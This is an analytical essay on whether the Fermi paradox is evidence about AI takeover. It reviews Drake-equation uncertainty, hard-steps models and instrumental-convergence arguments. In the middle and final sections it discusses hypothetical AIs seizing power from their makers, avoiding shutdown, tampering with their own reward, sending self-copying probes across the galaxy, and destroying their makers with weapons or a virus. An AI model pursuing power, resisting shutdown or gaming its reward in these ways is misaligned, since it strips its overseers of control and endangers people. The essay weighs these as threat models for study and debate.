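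Others pointed out that the extra rules would hinder a benign AI very little. A rule against using planets with life on them excludes few places, because most planets have none, even in the solar system. The rule makes no difference between galaxies, where there is nowhere to stop. An AI's goals also don't determine how fast its probes can travel. Even if being benign reduced their speed from 99.9999 to 99.999 per cent of the speed of light, the night sky would look the same to us.

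If kindness slowed a benign AI's expansion to one per cent of the speed of light, its probes would still cross the Galaxy in ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. The AI would therefore already be here unless it started very recently. The slower speed would matter more for distant galaxies, where the expansion might still be too small for us to notice.

The person who started the exchange disagreed at first, but two weeks later added a note accepting that any difference in how the two kinds of AI spread is trivial compared with the evidence the silence provides against both. The example above supports that concession. For the original claim to hold, constraints would have to make a benign AI roughly a hundred times less likely to expand, and nobody in the exchange suggested a constraint that severe.

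The fact that nothing has taken over the Earth may still count a little more against hostile AI than against benign AI, because a benign AI might notice that the Earth has life on it and leave it alone, whereas a hostile one presumably wouldn't. But "benign" here means benign to its makers. As another commenter observed, an AI that faithfully serves a species with horrifying values would be hostile to us. If alien makers care nothing for humans, their obedient AI may be as dangerous to us as a disobedient one. If a benign AI did share human values, it would be strange for it to sit nearby and watch people suffer. One commenter compared this to the religious problem of why a good God permits evil.

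### Do evolved values include restraint?

A better reason to think that b is smaller than a concerns where values come from. A civilisation that keeps control of its AI pursues the values that evolution gave its members, while a hostile AI could end up with almost any goals. One participant in the exchange argued that evolution is more likely than chance to produce creatures who care about restraint for its own sake, who leave some resources unused or respect the territory of others. Humans set aside wilderness, for example. So an AI that served evolved creatures would be somewhat more likely than a hostile one to leave the stars alone.

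Someone else couldn't imagine an intelligent species that didn't want to expand, since intelligence evolved as a tool for competing over resources. The reply was that creatures don't consciously pursue what natural selection favours. People use birth control, for example, and a big cat defends only enough territory to feed itself, because defending more would be wasted effort. Animal species do spread, but mostly because their populations grow.

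This seems right about individuals, but it doesn't make b small. A species can fill a continent without any of its members wanting it to, and a civilisation could fill a galaxy in the same way. Nearly every civilisation that keeps control would also have to choose restraint, and all of its factions would have to keep to it for millions of years. The participant who proposed the idea didn't claim that much, and agreed that if both kinds of AI would almost always consume galaxies, restraint is a poor explanation of the empty sky, and the silence raises the odds only "a little bit" that AI can be made to serve evolved values.

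One can also argue that b is larger than a. A commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* assumed that a successful benign AI would eventually colonise space, but wasn't sure that a hostile one would. The commenter thought most hostile AIs would be failed attempts at benign ones, whose goals would be hard to guess. If many hostile AIs break down or never colonise space, the silence counts slightly in favour of takeover. Nobody has shown that a and b differ by anywhere near a hundredfold in either direction.

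### When two dangers exclude each other

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller (2018) considers someone who has good evidence for two dangers, a Great Filter still ahead of us and an unfriendly AI, and who knows that at most one of them can be real. His Bayesian models describe how such evidence could arise and how to interpret it. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic about its long-term survival if it has convincing evidence for both dangers than if it has such evidence for only one.

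Whether this is true depends on why the evidence might be wrong. Suppose, in a made-up example that isn't Miller's, that there is initially a 10 per cent chance of a late filter, a 10 per cent chance of a ruinous AI and an 80 per cent chance of neither. Each danger has an alarm that always sounds if the danger is real and sounds one time in four if it isn't. If only the filter alarm sounds, the chance that the filter is real is 33 per cent, and the AI danger is ruled out because its alarm is silent. If both sound, each danger has a 25 per cent chance of being real. In this example, the AI alarm makes the filter less likely, since the two dangers exclude each other, but it raises the chance that one of them is real from 33 to 50 per cent.

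Now suppose that both alarms depend on the same human judgement, which is perfect half the time and worthless the other half, when each alarm sounds at random. If only one alarm sounds, the chance that humanity faces one of the dangers is 43 per cent. If both sound, the judgement must be worthless, because perfect judgement would never set off alarms for two dangers that cannot both be real. The alarms then carry no information, so the chance of danger returns to its starting value of 20 per cent. Likewise, someone convinced by the cases for both a late filter and ruinous AI might suspect that they are too easily convinced by gloomy arguments, which is why the word "possibly" in Miller's conclusion is important.

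Miller's whole argument depends on the assumption that the two dangers are anti-correlated, meaning that the more likely one is, the less likely the other. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) summarises a talk in which he supports this assumption with essentially the same reason as Lewis, that we would see the growing region an unfriendly AI had taken over unless the region was growing at the speed of light.

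In the formula, a late filter means that N is very large. The sky can then be silent only if q is tiny, and since q is the sum of ta and (1 − t)b, both of these must be tiny. A late filter therefore makes takeover followed by expansion improbable, but for the same reason it also makes it improbable that humans will keep control of their AI and settle the Galaxy. Miller's anti-correlation holds between a late filter and any kind of expansion, so both futures are more likely if the filter is behind us.

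The writer who summarised the talk doubted the assumption. An AI could be far cleverer than its makers and still be unable to foresee everything it causes. Several times in the history of life, organisms' success has led to disaster. Early microbes, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. The writer saw no reason why alien machines should be exempt. If AIs nearly always ruined themselves before they could expand, *a* would be close to zero, and both of Miller's dangers could be real at once.

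## Whether there were earlier civilisations at all

Premise 1 requires that comparable civilisations arose before us and near enough to matter, which means a large N in the formula for silence. People usually expect a large N because life could have started in so many places. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate* that there are around 10¹⁸ habitable Earths in our past light cone, a few times 10¹⁷ of them older than our own.

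But N is that count multiplied by the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilisation, and nobody knows that chance. If it is one in 10¹², N is a million. If it is one in 10³⁰, N is a trillionth and we are almost certainly the first. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, point out that the chance of life starting on a suitable planet could be arbitrarily small without contradicting anything scientists know. Some published estimates are so low that we would not expect life to start even once among all the stars in the observable universe.

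### Multiplying best guesses

People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors. These are the rate of star formation in the Galaxy, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fractions of such planets that successively develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The product is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time. N counts civilisations across the whole past light cone, including those that have since died out, but it depends on the same unknown biological factors.

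*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) observes that the Drake equation can give almost any answer, depending on the assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues found published results from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations. They think even this range is too narrow, because researchers tend to choose one best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses, which treats every guess as certain.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a made-up example to show how multiplying best guesses can understate the chance of an empty galaxy. Suppose that nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and that each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But drawing each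 factor at random from its range, over and over, gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. A few low factors are enough to make an empty galaxy likely. If five of the nine are 0.02 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.03.

Slate Star Codex Abridged's *SSC Journal Club Dissolving The Fermi Paradox* gives an even simpler version. God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find none.

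For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range that reflects scientific uncertainty. Most of the ranges span one to three powers of ten, but the range for the lifetime of a civilisation spans eight, and the range for the origin of life spans 200. Of those 200, about three come from uncertainty about the time available for life to start, at least twenty from the amount of suitable material, and the rest from the rate at which such material turns into something alive. That rate could be extremely low if chemistry had to find a working molecule by random search. For comparison, a protein that moved through possible shapes at random would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to fold. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to, and nobody knows whether a comparable shortcut existed before evolution began.

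They described this uncertainty with a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. They also tried recombining other researchers' published guesses at random. In their results, "alone" means that the expected number of civilisations in the region is below one.

| | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
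|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after finding no signal from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their own ranges, given that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations that can settle the Galaxy generally do. Adding that row's evidence lowered the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of about 10³⁷, but left the median lifetime of civilisations roughly unchanged. Nearly all of the change falls on the factor we know least about. This weakens the argument about AI, because most people's uncertainty about takeover spans far fewer powers of ten. A range from one per cent to near certainty, for example, spans only two. The same reasoning could still suggest an obstacle in our future if a later factor were just as uncertain, a possibility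 Sandberg and colleagues allow for. The chance that a civilisation expands at all might be such a factor, but it applies to civilisations that control their AI as well as those that have lost control of it.

### How wide should the range be?

The result depends almost entirely on that standard deviation of 50. A bell curve that wide gives a 33 per cent chance that life starts on fewer than one habitable planet in 10²². With a standard deviation of 10, the chance would be 1.4 per cent. Sandberg and colleagues checked two other changes, but neither made the curve narrower. Moving its centre up by ten powers of ten made little difference, and using the most optimistic published values for all the other factors still gave a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

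The width of the range is hard to justify because it comes from imagining that chemistry offers no shortcuts to life. If ordinary chemistry favours the formation of life, the low end is far too low. Nobody has shown that it does, so a very wide range is reasonable, but Sandberg and colleagues say that the 38 per cent figure reflects ignorance.

The general shape of their curve, with most of its weight at the extremes, is easier to defend. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) reports an argument by the astronomers David Kipping and Geraint Lewis. If you drop an unknown compound into many beakers of water, you expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, because dissolving in about half would need a delicate balance. Likewise, life probably starts on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any. The silence can help us tell frequent takeovers from rare ones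 only if N lies between about one and a few hundred, and the beaker argument suggests that a value in that range is unlikely.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that Sandberg and colleagues ignore the one civilisation we know about, our own. Baak and Snoek rule out any expected number of civilisations in the observable universe below 0.051, because the chance of even one existing would then be under 5 per cent. When they rerun the model with this limit, the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy falls from 48 to 32 per cent, and the probability that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 26 to 2.4 per cent.

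The usual reply, from the physicist Brandon Carter, is that anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where life started, whether life is easy or hard to start. Balbi and Lingam compare this to sleeping while someone draws balls from an urn and wakes you only when a white one appears. You would see a white ball however rare they were. Baak and Snoek side with Daniel Whitmire, who thinks we should ask how probable the evidence was beforehand. For example, a long run of heads is evidence for a two-headed coin even though the tosses are over.

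The coin is a poor comparison, because we would have been there to see tails. If the universe extends far enough beyond what we can see, civilisations arise somewhere even at very low odds, and each finds itself alone in its own observable region. Our existence rules out small values only if we may count it as evidence for theories with more observers, which is close to the self-indication assumption. Even then, this adds little support for premise 1. With an expected number of one, Baak and Snoek give a 42 per cent chance that another civilisation exists anywhere in the observable universe, and most of that volume is too far away for anything to have reached us.

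### Hard steps

Life seems to have appeared on Earth soon after the planet could support it, which looks like evidence that it starts easily. Lineweaver and Davis concluded from this, with 95 per cent confidence, that life arises on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) attributes this result to an overconfident starting belief about that percentage. There is also a selection effect. If intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve from the first cell, planets where life started late won't have them yet.

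Carter found different evidence in the timing of our appearance. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) retraces his 1983 argument. The Sun shines steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared after roughly five. Carter compared these times with the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like ours. If that average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. If the two were about equal, it would be an odd coincidence, since biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other. Carter therefore concluded that the average is far longer than the Sun's lifetime. In that case, almost no planet produces intelligent observers before its star dies, and the few that do often produce them late in the star's life.

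A "hard step" is one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. If evolution must complete n of them in order, the chance of finishing by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. Among the few planets that finish, the average finishing time is n/(n + 1) of the time available. With one step, that average is half, which fits our having arrived about five billion years into a habitable period of ten billion. Later climate models suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only another billion years or so. That would put us about 80 per cent of the way through, which fits four or five steps. Carter raised his count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

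N depends on how hard the steps are, and the timing cannot show this, because we would arrive at the same point in our planet's history in both of the cases below. Suppose there are five steps, and each would take on average a hundred times longer than the time available. Roughly one planet in 10¹² completes them all, so 10¹⁸ habitable planets produce about 800,000 civilisations. *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (Behroozi and Peeples, 2015) estimates that the Milky Way has about a billion Earth-like planets, so we would still probably be alone in it. If each step would instead take ten thousand times longer than the time available, N falls to about 0.0001.

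Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them are fairly even, as Carter's model predicts. But a step can look unique because its other examples died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists widely thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have noticed this second case.

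The first success can also prevent a second. Early oxygen producers may have outcompeted any rivals before they evolved working chemistry of their own, and the oxygen released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans appeared so late because the Earth's environment couldn't support us earlier. People need at least half of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 per cent of the planet's history. Evolution may have moved quickly each time the environment allowed the next step.

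They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their explanation partly replaces his biological coincidence with a geological one. It leaves open why oxygen took billions of years to build up in the air, a time comparable to the life of a star, rather than far less or far more. They suggest that on other planets this might happen faster, more slowly or never. Their account also does more to explain when life could have begun on Earth than to show that life was likely to begin.

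If they are right about every step, and planets like the Earth are common, N could be enormous. If N is 10¹⁵, the formula for silence allows no more than about one civilisation in 10¹⁵ to expand. So the silence is evidence against their model, unless almost no civilisations expand, with or without a takeover.

### Early or late?

Civilisations elsewhere had plenty of time to develop before ours. According to *The Habitability of our Evolving Galaxy* (2018), the first habitable planets in the Milky Way appeared more than ten billion years ago. That was over 5.5 billion years before Earth formed, and complex life took about four billion years to appear on Earth.

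Behroozi and Peeples found that the Earth formed after about 80 per cent of the Earth-like planets that exist today. They warn against concluding much from this, because a species that evolves quickly will count planets before many younger ones have formed, and so will find that its own planet came late.

The Earth formed early. If the gas around galaxies keeps cooling into stars, at least 92 per cent of Earth-like planets are still to come. *On the Habitability of Our Universe* (2016) finds that, unless small stars are bad for life, life is most likely to exist about ten trillion years from now. Hanson's grabby aliens would be one explanation for why we are early, since they would occupy the later planets before anyone could evolve there.

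Behroozi and Peeples infer from the Earth's early date that there is at most an 8 per cent chance that we are the only civilisation the universe will ever have. They assume that we are the first of M civilisations, spread evenly over past and future planets. The chance of our early date is then proportional to M × 0.92^(M − 1), which is 1 when M is 1 and peaks at about 4.8 when M is 12. Our date is therefore at most five times as likely under any other total as it is if we are the only one. Someone who began 99 per cent sure that we are the only one should still be at least 95 per cent sure. The other civilisations in this calculation also come after us, so they can't support premise 1.

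### What typicality can support

The Copernican principle works well in astronomy, where it means that the universe should look much the same from any position. The argument about AI needs a stronger version, that whatever happened here has probably happened in countless other places. Balbi and Lingam ask how we are supposed to be typical, and of which group. The Sun isn't a typical star, since most stars are smaller and dimmer. The Earth is typical of planets like the Earth, but knowing that doesn't help the argument.

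A letter in Inference suggests treating the Earth as a planet drawn at random, with each planet weighted by its chance of producing a civilisation. If one planet in a million has a one in a thousand chance and all the others have a one in a trillion chance, about 99.9 per cent of civilisations arise on the favoured planets. So even if our civilisation is typical, we could learn almost nothing from it about an ordinary planet.

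Typicality can therefore lend some support to premise 3, that what is likely for us was likely for other civilisations, but only if other civilisations existed. It can't show that they did. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses typicality both to support premise 3 and to argue that other civilisations existed.

If we assume that we are typical and that AI takeovers are frequent, an empty sky tests both assumptions together. The assumption that we are typical can do badly on this test. With the ranges chosen by Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that we are not alone in the observable universe falls from 62 per cent to 15 per cent once we take into account that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy. Anyone who still assumes that we are typical, and concludes instead that takeovers are not frequent, would at least need independent grounds for thinking that civilisations are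 common.

### A second origin of life

Finding life that began independently of ours would supply some of those grounds. In the model of Sandberg and colleagues, nearly all of the chance that we are alone in the observable universe comes from the possibility that life hardly ever starts. If life starts on every habitable planet, the model expects at least one civilisation per 100,000 galaxies, even with the other six factors at their lowest allowed values. That is far too many for us to be alone in the observable universe. On the same assumption, the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way drops from 52 to about 10 per cent, before taking into account the lack of any sign of aliens.

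Those figures depend on a narrow range for the chance that a living planet produces intelligence, with a minimum of one in a thousand. If the later steps towards intelligence could be as hard as the origin of life, we would learn much less from finding simple life elsewhere. We would learn more from fossils of complex cells or animals, because they would show that some of those later steps had also happened twice.

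Mars is the nearest place to look. Ancient life there would be bad news for the reason Hanson gave, while Mills and colleagues point out that finding worlds that had always been sterile would suggest that the filter lies behind us. Martian life would count as a second origin only if it began independently of life on Earth, since meteorite impacts have thrown rocks between the two planets and could have carried life with them.

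Nobody has yet confirmed life beyond Earth, and Baak and Snoek in March 2026 still had to treat life on Earth as a single data point. A candidate sign, such as an unusual mineral on Mars or a gas in the air of a distant planet, deserves less weight than a confirmed discovery. Suppose we think it equally likely that life starts easily or hardly ever, and that a search would find a particular sign 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, because chemistry without life can also produce it. Finding the sign would raise the probability that life starts easily from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving a 25 per cent chance that it hardly ever starts.

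Telescopes that study the atmospheres of distant planets could eventually test the steps separately. Mills and colleagues predict that if life is hard to start, gases produced by life will be rare on Earth-like planets. If only oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, and few should have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older planets, and so should technosignatures. Finding oxygen-rich atmospheres but no technosignatures would make premise 1 more plausible, but it would also fit with intelligence being the hard step.

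## Whether an AI that took over would spread, stay at home or perish

If AIs that overthrew their civilisations never left home, the Earth would be untouched even in a universe full of older civilisations. Premise 4 assumes instead that an AI that took over would expand. The silence can reassure us about takeover only if *a*, the chance of expansion after a takeover, is far larger than *b*, the chance of expansion without one. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so every estimate of *a* rests on reasoning about the goals and abilities such a system would have.

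### Why many different goals might lead into space

The usual argument for a high *a* is instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Almost any agent has a reason to protect itself and its goal, because it can't pursue the goal if it no longer exists and won't if the goal has changed. Most projects also go better with more intelligence, better technology and more resources. Bostrom's extreme example, as Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence*, is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. Because the digits never end, it would have a reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources".

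An AI whose goal is confined to one planet may still have reasons to control places beyond it, as a means to that goal. Suppose an AI only wants to keep one statue standing. The statue is safer if the AI can deflect asteroids, which gives it a reason to control the planetary system. The planet's star will eventually die, and a rival might arrive from another star long before that, so the AI also has a reason to watch the neighbouring stars and perhaps occupy them.

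Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, turns this kind of reasoning into an inequality. Sending backups to other stars is rational if pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation without backups, V is the value the civilisation places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups. He thinks c is tiny for a civilisation with automated industry in space. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the solar energy that falls on a one-square-kilometre collector near the Earth in nine hours.

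This argument justifies sending some backups, but gives little reason to fill a galaxy. If each backup independently has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing all of them is one in a million with three backups and one in 10²⁰ with ten, so further copies add almost no safety. An AI that only wanted to be safe could stop after a few dozen stars, and we would probably never know about it unless the Sun was one of them. The argument can explain an AI spreading across the Galaxy only if the AI has a goal that is never satisfied or fears threats that only distant territory can reduce.

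### How much the convergence argument proves

An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accuses Bostrom and many later writers of making this inference too quickly. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI is likely to disempower humanity, one has to show that many AIs would want power and would accept our permanent loss of control in order to get it.

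Gallow uses decision theory to test whether rational agents would tend to pursue the means on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing, and treats those desires as a random draw from all possible ones. For any two options, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more options, or with a series of choices, some kinds of choice do become more likely, and he finds three such biases:

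- **Leaving less to chance.** The value of an option with many possible outcomes is an average over all of them, and averages are rarely extreme. An option with a predictable outcome is therefore more often the best one available (and more often the worst). The effect can be small. In his example with three options, the agent chooses them 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes in all, today's is the agent's favourite only one time in five, so it will probably wait.
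- **Keeping its desires.** An agent that keeps its present desires can later pick whichever outcome it now prefers. If it changes them, its future self may pick something else.

He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive, and calls the convergence thesis "mostly false". An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. Distant stars are useless for any goal with a near deadline.

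The bias towards having more choices later might favour expansion, since each new star brings new decisions, but Gallow shows that it can also lead an agent to risk its own destruction. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires will usually play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. The bias towards leaving less to chance probably counts against expansion, because an AI that sends copies of itself to a thousand stars can't predict what they will do there.

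Others have tried to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, positions from which the agent can reach more states are better at least as often as they are worse. Being switched off is a state the agent can't leave, so staying on is better in most shuffles. Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will enter it. Either there is an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what they will do. If counting states is a good guide, an AI with more to explore in its own simulations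 than in the Galaxy would tend to stay at home.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this often predicts little, because many options can't be ranked by power unless we know what the agent wants. He finds that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In his model, the value of a position depends on the best prospects the agent can reach from it, so a position from which the agent can reach every prospect is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent's goal.

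An AI that has taken over a planet is close to that position. Some of Thorstad's doubts also no longer apply to it, since they are mainly about whether AIs would seize power at all. Those doubts bear more on *t*, the chance of takeover, than on *a*. If an AI has overruled its makers, any concern it had for them did not stop it. But it might have wanted control of one planet for a narrow reason, such as preventing anyone from switching it off, and have no use for more power.

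### Why a few expanding AIs could be enough

The argument from silence doesn't depend on most AIs expanding. Suppose that AI takes over a thousand civilisations, that 999 of the AIs never leave home, and that the remaining one spreads to a million stars. That AI would hold 99.9 per cent of the star systems under AI control. Anyone who met an AI in such a galaxy would almost certainly meet the one that spread, however unusual its motives were.

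The same thing can happen among the copies that one AI sends out. If a fault or a change of goal leads some copies to build more probes than others, the descendants of those copies will occupy most of the new star systems. The copies far from home could then be much more inclined to build probes than the original AI was.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that machines may overtake humans within a century or two, and that any alien intelligence we detect would probably be electronic, perhaps living in deep space and lasting for billions of years. They don't think this makes the Fermi paradox much worse, because they say the evolution of machines won't involve natural selection, which favours the fittest, and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist". The machines may lead quiet, contemplative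 lives.

A machine designed by other machines need not inherit an animal's drives, but selection can act on anything that copies itself if the copies differ in ways that affect how many further copies they make. Machines that build other machines could easily meet these conditions. Rees and Livio may be right about an AI that never copies itself or makes only identical copies, but to explain the silence they would have to be right about every AI. Hart made the same objection to explaining the silence by supposing that aliens are contemplative.

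Ivliev also argues that a universal refusal to expand would be unstable, because advanced civilisations need not share values, and a small minority that wanted to preserve knowledge or observe other worlds would be enough to start expanding. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, a civilisation could reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems he would target within 100 light years. If each successful probe led to two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

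Selection can't begin, however, until something leaves home. If there are many AIs and they differ, at least one is more likely to expand, but we can't infer much from this about whether any particular AI would. If there have only ever been five takeovers, all five AIs could easily have stayed at home.

### Reasons to stay at home

An AI might stay at home because it has already achieved its goal. If its goal were to make a million paperclips, it could do so without leaving its planet. Whether it would then stop depends on how its goal works. An AI that maximises the probability that it has made a million paperclips can always recount them, guard them or make spares, and if it cares about nothing else, it would use a galaxy's resources for even a tiny gain in certainty. An AI that accepts any plan that is good enough has no such reason to expand, although it might still happen to pick a plan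 that uses other stars. An AI is more likely to stay if its goal gives some weight to the drawbacks of expansion, such as delay or disturbance.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) suggests why advanced AIs in general might be content with little. The benefits of material resources often grow only logarithmically, as life satisfaction does with income. If stars worked the same way, going from one star to ten would add as much benefit as going from ten billion to a hundred billion. An already rich agent loses little by sharing, so cooperation becomes easier as wealth grows. Vallstrom thinks that evolution in a broad sense would also push AIs towards cooperation, and that they might then have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies.

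The evidence for those logarithmic returns comes from humans, though, and an AI that wants paperclips gets twice as many from twice as much metal. Even a small benefit can justify launching probes that copy themselves, because whoever launches the first few needs very few resources to do it. Vallstrom also relies partly on the silence itself. He thinks older societies or AIs probably exist, and takes the lack of any sign of them as a hint that they are cooperative. For anyone who doubts that they exist, the silence is not evidence of cooperation.

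He also points out that colonisation can't stay exponential for long, because only the colonies at the edge have new space to expand into. Even with this limit, he estimates that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light from a site near the centre of the Galaxy could colonise all of it in about 500,000 years.

An AI might also stay at home because it has tampered with its own reward. Developers train some AI systems with a numerical reward for doing well, and a system that controlled its own hardware could set that number to its maximum. Thorstad mentions a similar case in which an agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, learned to put a bucket over its head. An AI in charge of a planet might manipulate its reward too and lose interest in the rest of the universe.

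But it would then need to protect the hardware that stores its reward, for the same reasons that another AI might protect a statue. How far it would go to protect it depends on how much it cares about the distant future. If it discounts future rewards by one per cent a year, a reward in a thousand years counts for about 1/23,000 of what it would today, and the death of its star counts for practically nothing. An impatient AI of this kind seems among the more likely to take over without expanding.

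Distance gives an AI another reason to stay at home. A colony 1,000 light years away would take 2,000 years to answer a question, and by then it may have redesigned itself many times. An AI that sends out copies is therefore creating agents as capable as itself that it can't supervise, much as its own makers did. This matters less if the AI doesn't mind its goals changing. Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's desires in many decisions, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

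An AI that worried about rebellion could send out machines too simple to rebel. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that probes that copy themselves without limit could infect the Galaxy. Ivliev replies that a cautious AI would limit the copying, monitor it locally and build in a way to stop it. Those limits have to hold in every copy, because a copy that escaped them would leave more descendants than the rest.

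Fear of rivals might also keep an AI at home, since an expansion that used whole stars could reveal its position to an older and stronger AI. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) imagines a similar threat, an AI that moves through the cosmos and wipes out any biological competitors that make themselves known. But the same fear could be a reason to spread as fast as possible, because an AI on a single planet is easy to destroy and leaves the surrounding resources to whoever arrives first. The threat is also real only if some other AI has expanded, though an AI hiding at home couldn't be sure that none had.

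### Cheap probes and quiet expansion

According to many older explanations of the silence, travel between stars takes too many resources to be worthwhile. Ivliev argues that AI and automation weaken this explanation and so make the absence of probes harder to explain. Machines need no life support, can wait for thousands of years and can fail in large numbers without anyone dying. He thinks the crucial threshold is the ability to run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. A civilisation past that threshold could send probes using so few resources that we would need a special explanation if it sent none.

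He considers four possible reasons why we see no clear sign of probes: no such civilisation arose near enough and long enough ago, civilisations spread very thinly, their probes are here but too small for us to notice, or some ethical or social constraint holds them all back. He prefers the first because it doesn't require many independent civilisations to behave alike. This is one half of his "quiet expansion filter", which places the hard step before automated industry in space.

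The other half is a prediction that successful expansion would be quiet. Small machines would use little power, hibernate for long periods, limit how much they copy themselves and leave living planets alone. Sparsely scattered probes of this kind don't count as expansion, so an AI could be very likely to send out probes and still have a low *a*.

The two halves are hard to reconcile, because Ivliev relies on varied values to argue that somebody would send probes, but if values vary that much, somebody would probably also be loud. He prefers the view that no such civilisation arose nearby, but only tentatively, because he admits that searches for alien artefacts in the solar system remain underdeveloped. Cheap automated industry would also be available to civilisations that control their AI, so if he is right about the costs, *b* rises along with *a* and the silence is mainly evidence that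 there are few civilisations.

### AI as the Great Filter

If AIs usually destroyed their makers and then perished too, they could explain the silence without anything leaving its home planet. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is the filter because it develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, while energy, materials and the needs of living bodies limit space travel. A civilisation may therefore build superintelligent AI within decades, but need many decades or even centuries to establish a colony that can survive on its own.

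Until a civilisation has such a colony, a single disaster can destroy it. Garrett describes two possible disasters. In one, rival groups give AI control of weapons, and its rapid decisions escalate a conflict into nuclear war. In the other, a superintelligent AI regards its makers as a nuisance and releases a deadly virus. He concludes that civilisations typically stay detectable for only 100 to 200 years.

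He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He estimates the astronomical factors at about 0.1 a year and the biological and technological ones, optimistically, at about 0.1. A new civilisation would then appear in the Galaxy about once a century, and with lifetimes of 100 to 200 years, one or two would exist at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing. But he gets this lifetime by assuming that disaster strikes before a civilisation can spread to other planets. A lifetime of 10,000 years would still give only about a hundred civilisations among a few hundred billion stars, and existing searches could easily have missed those too.

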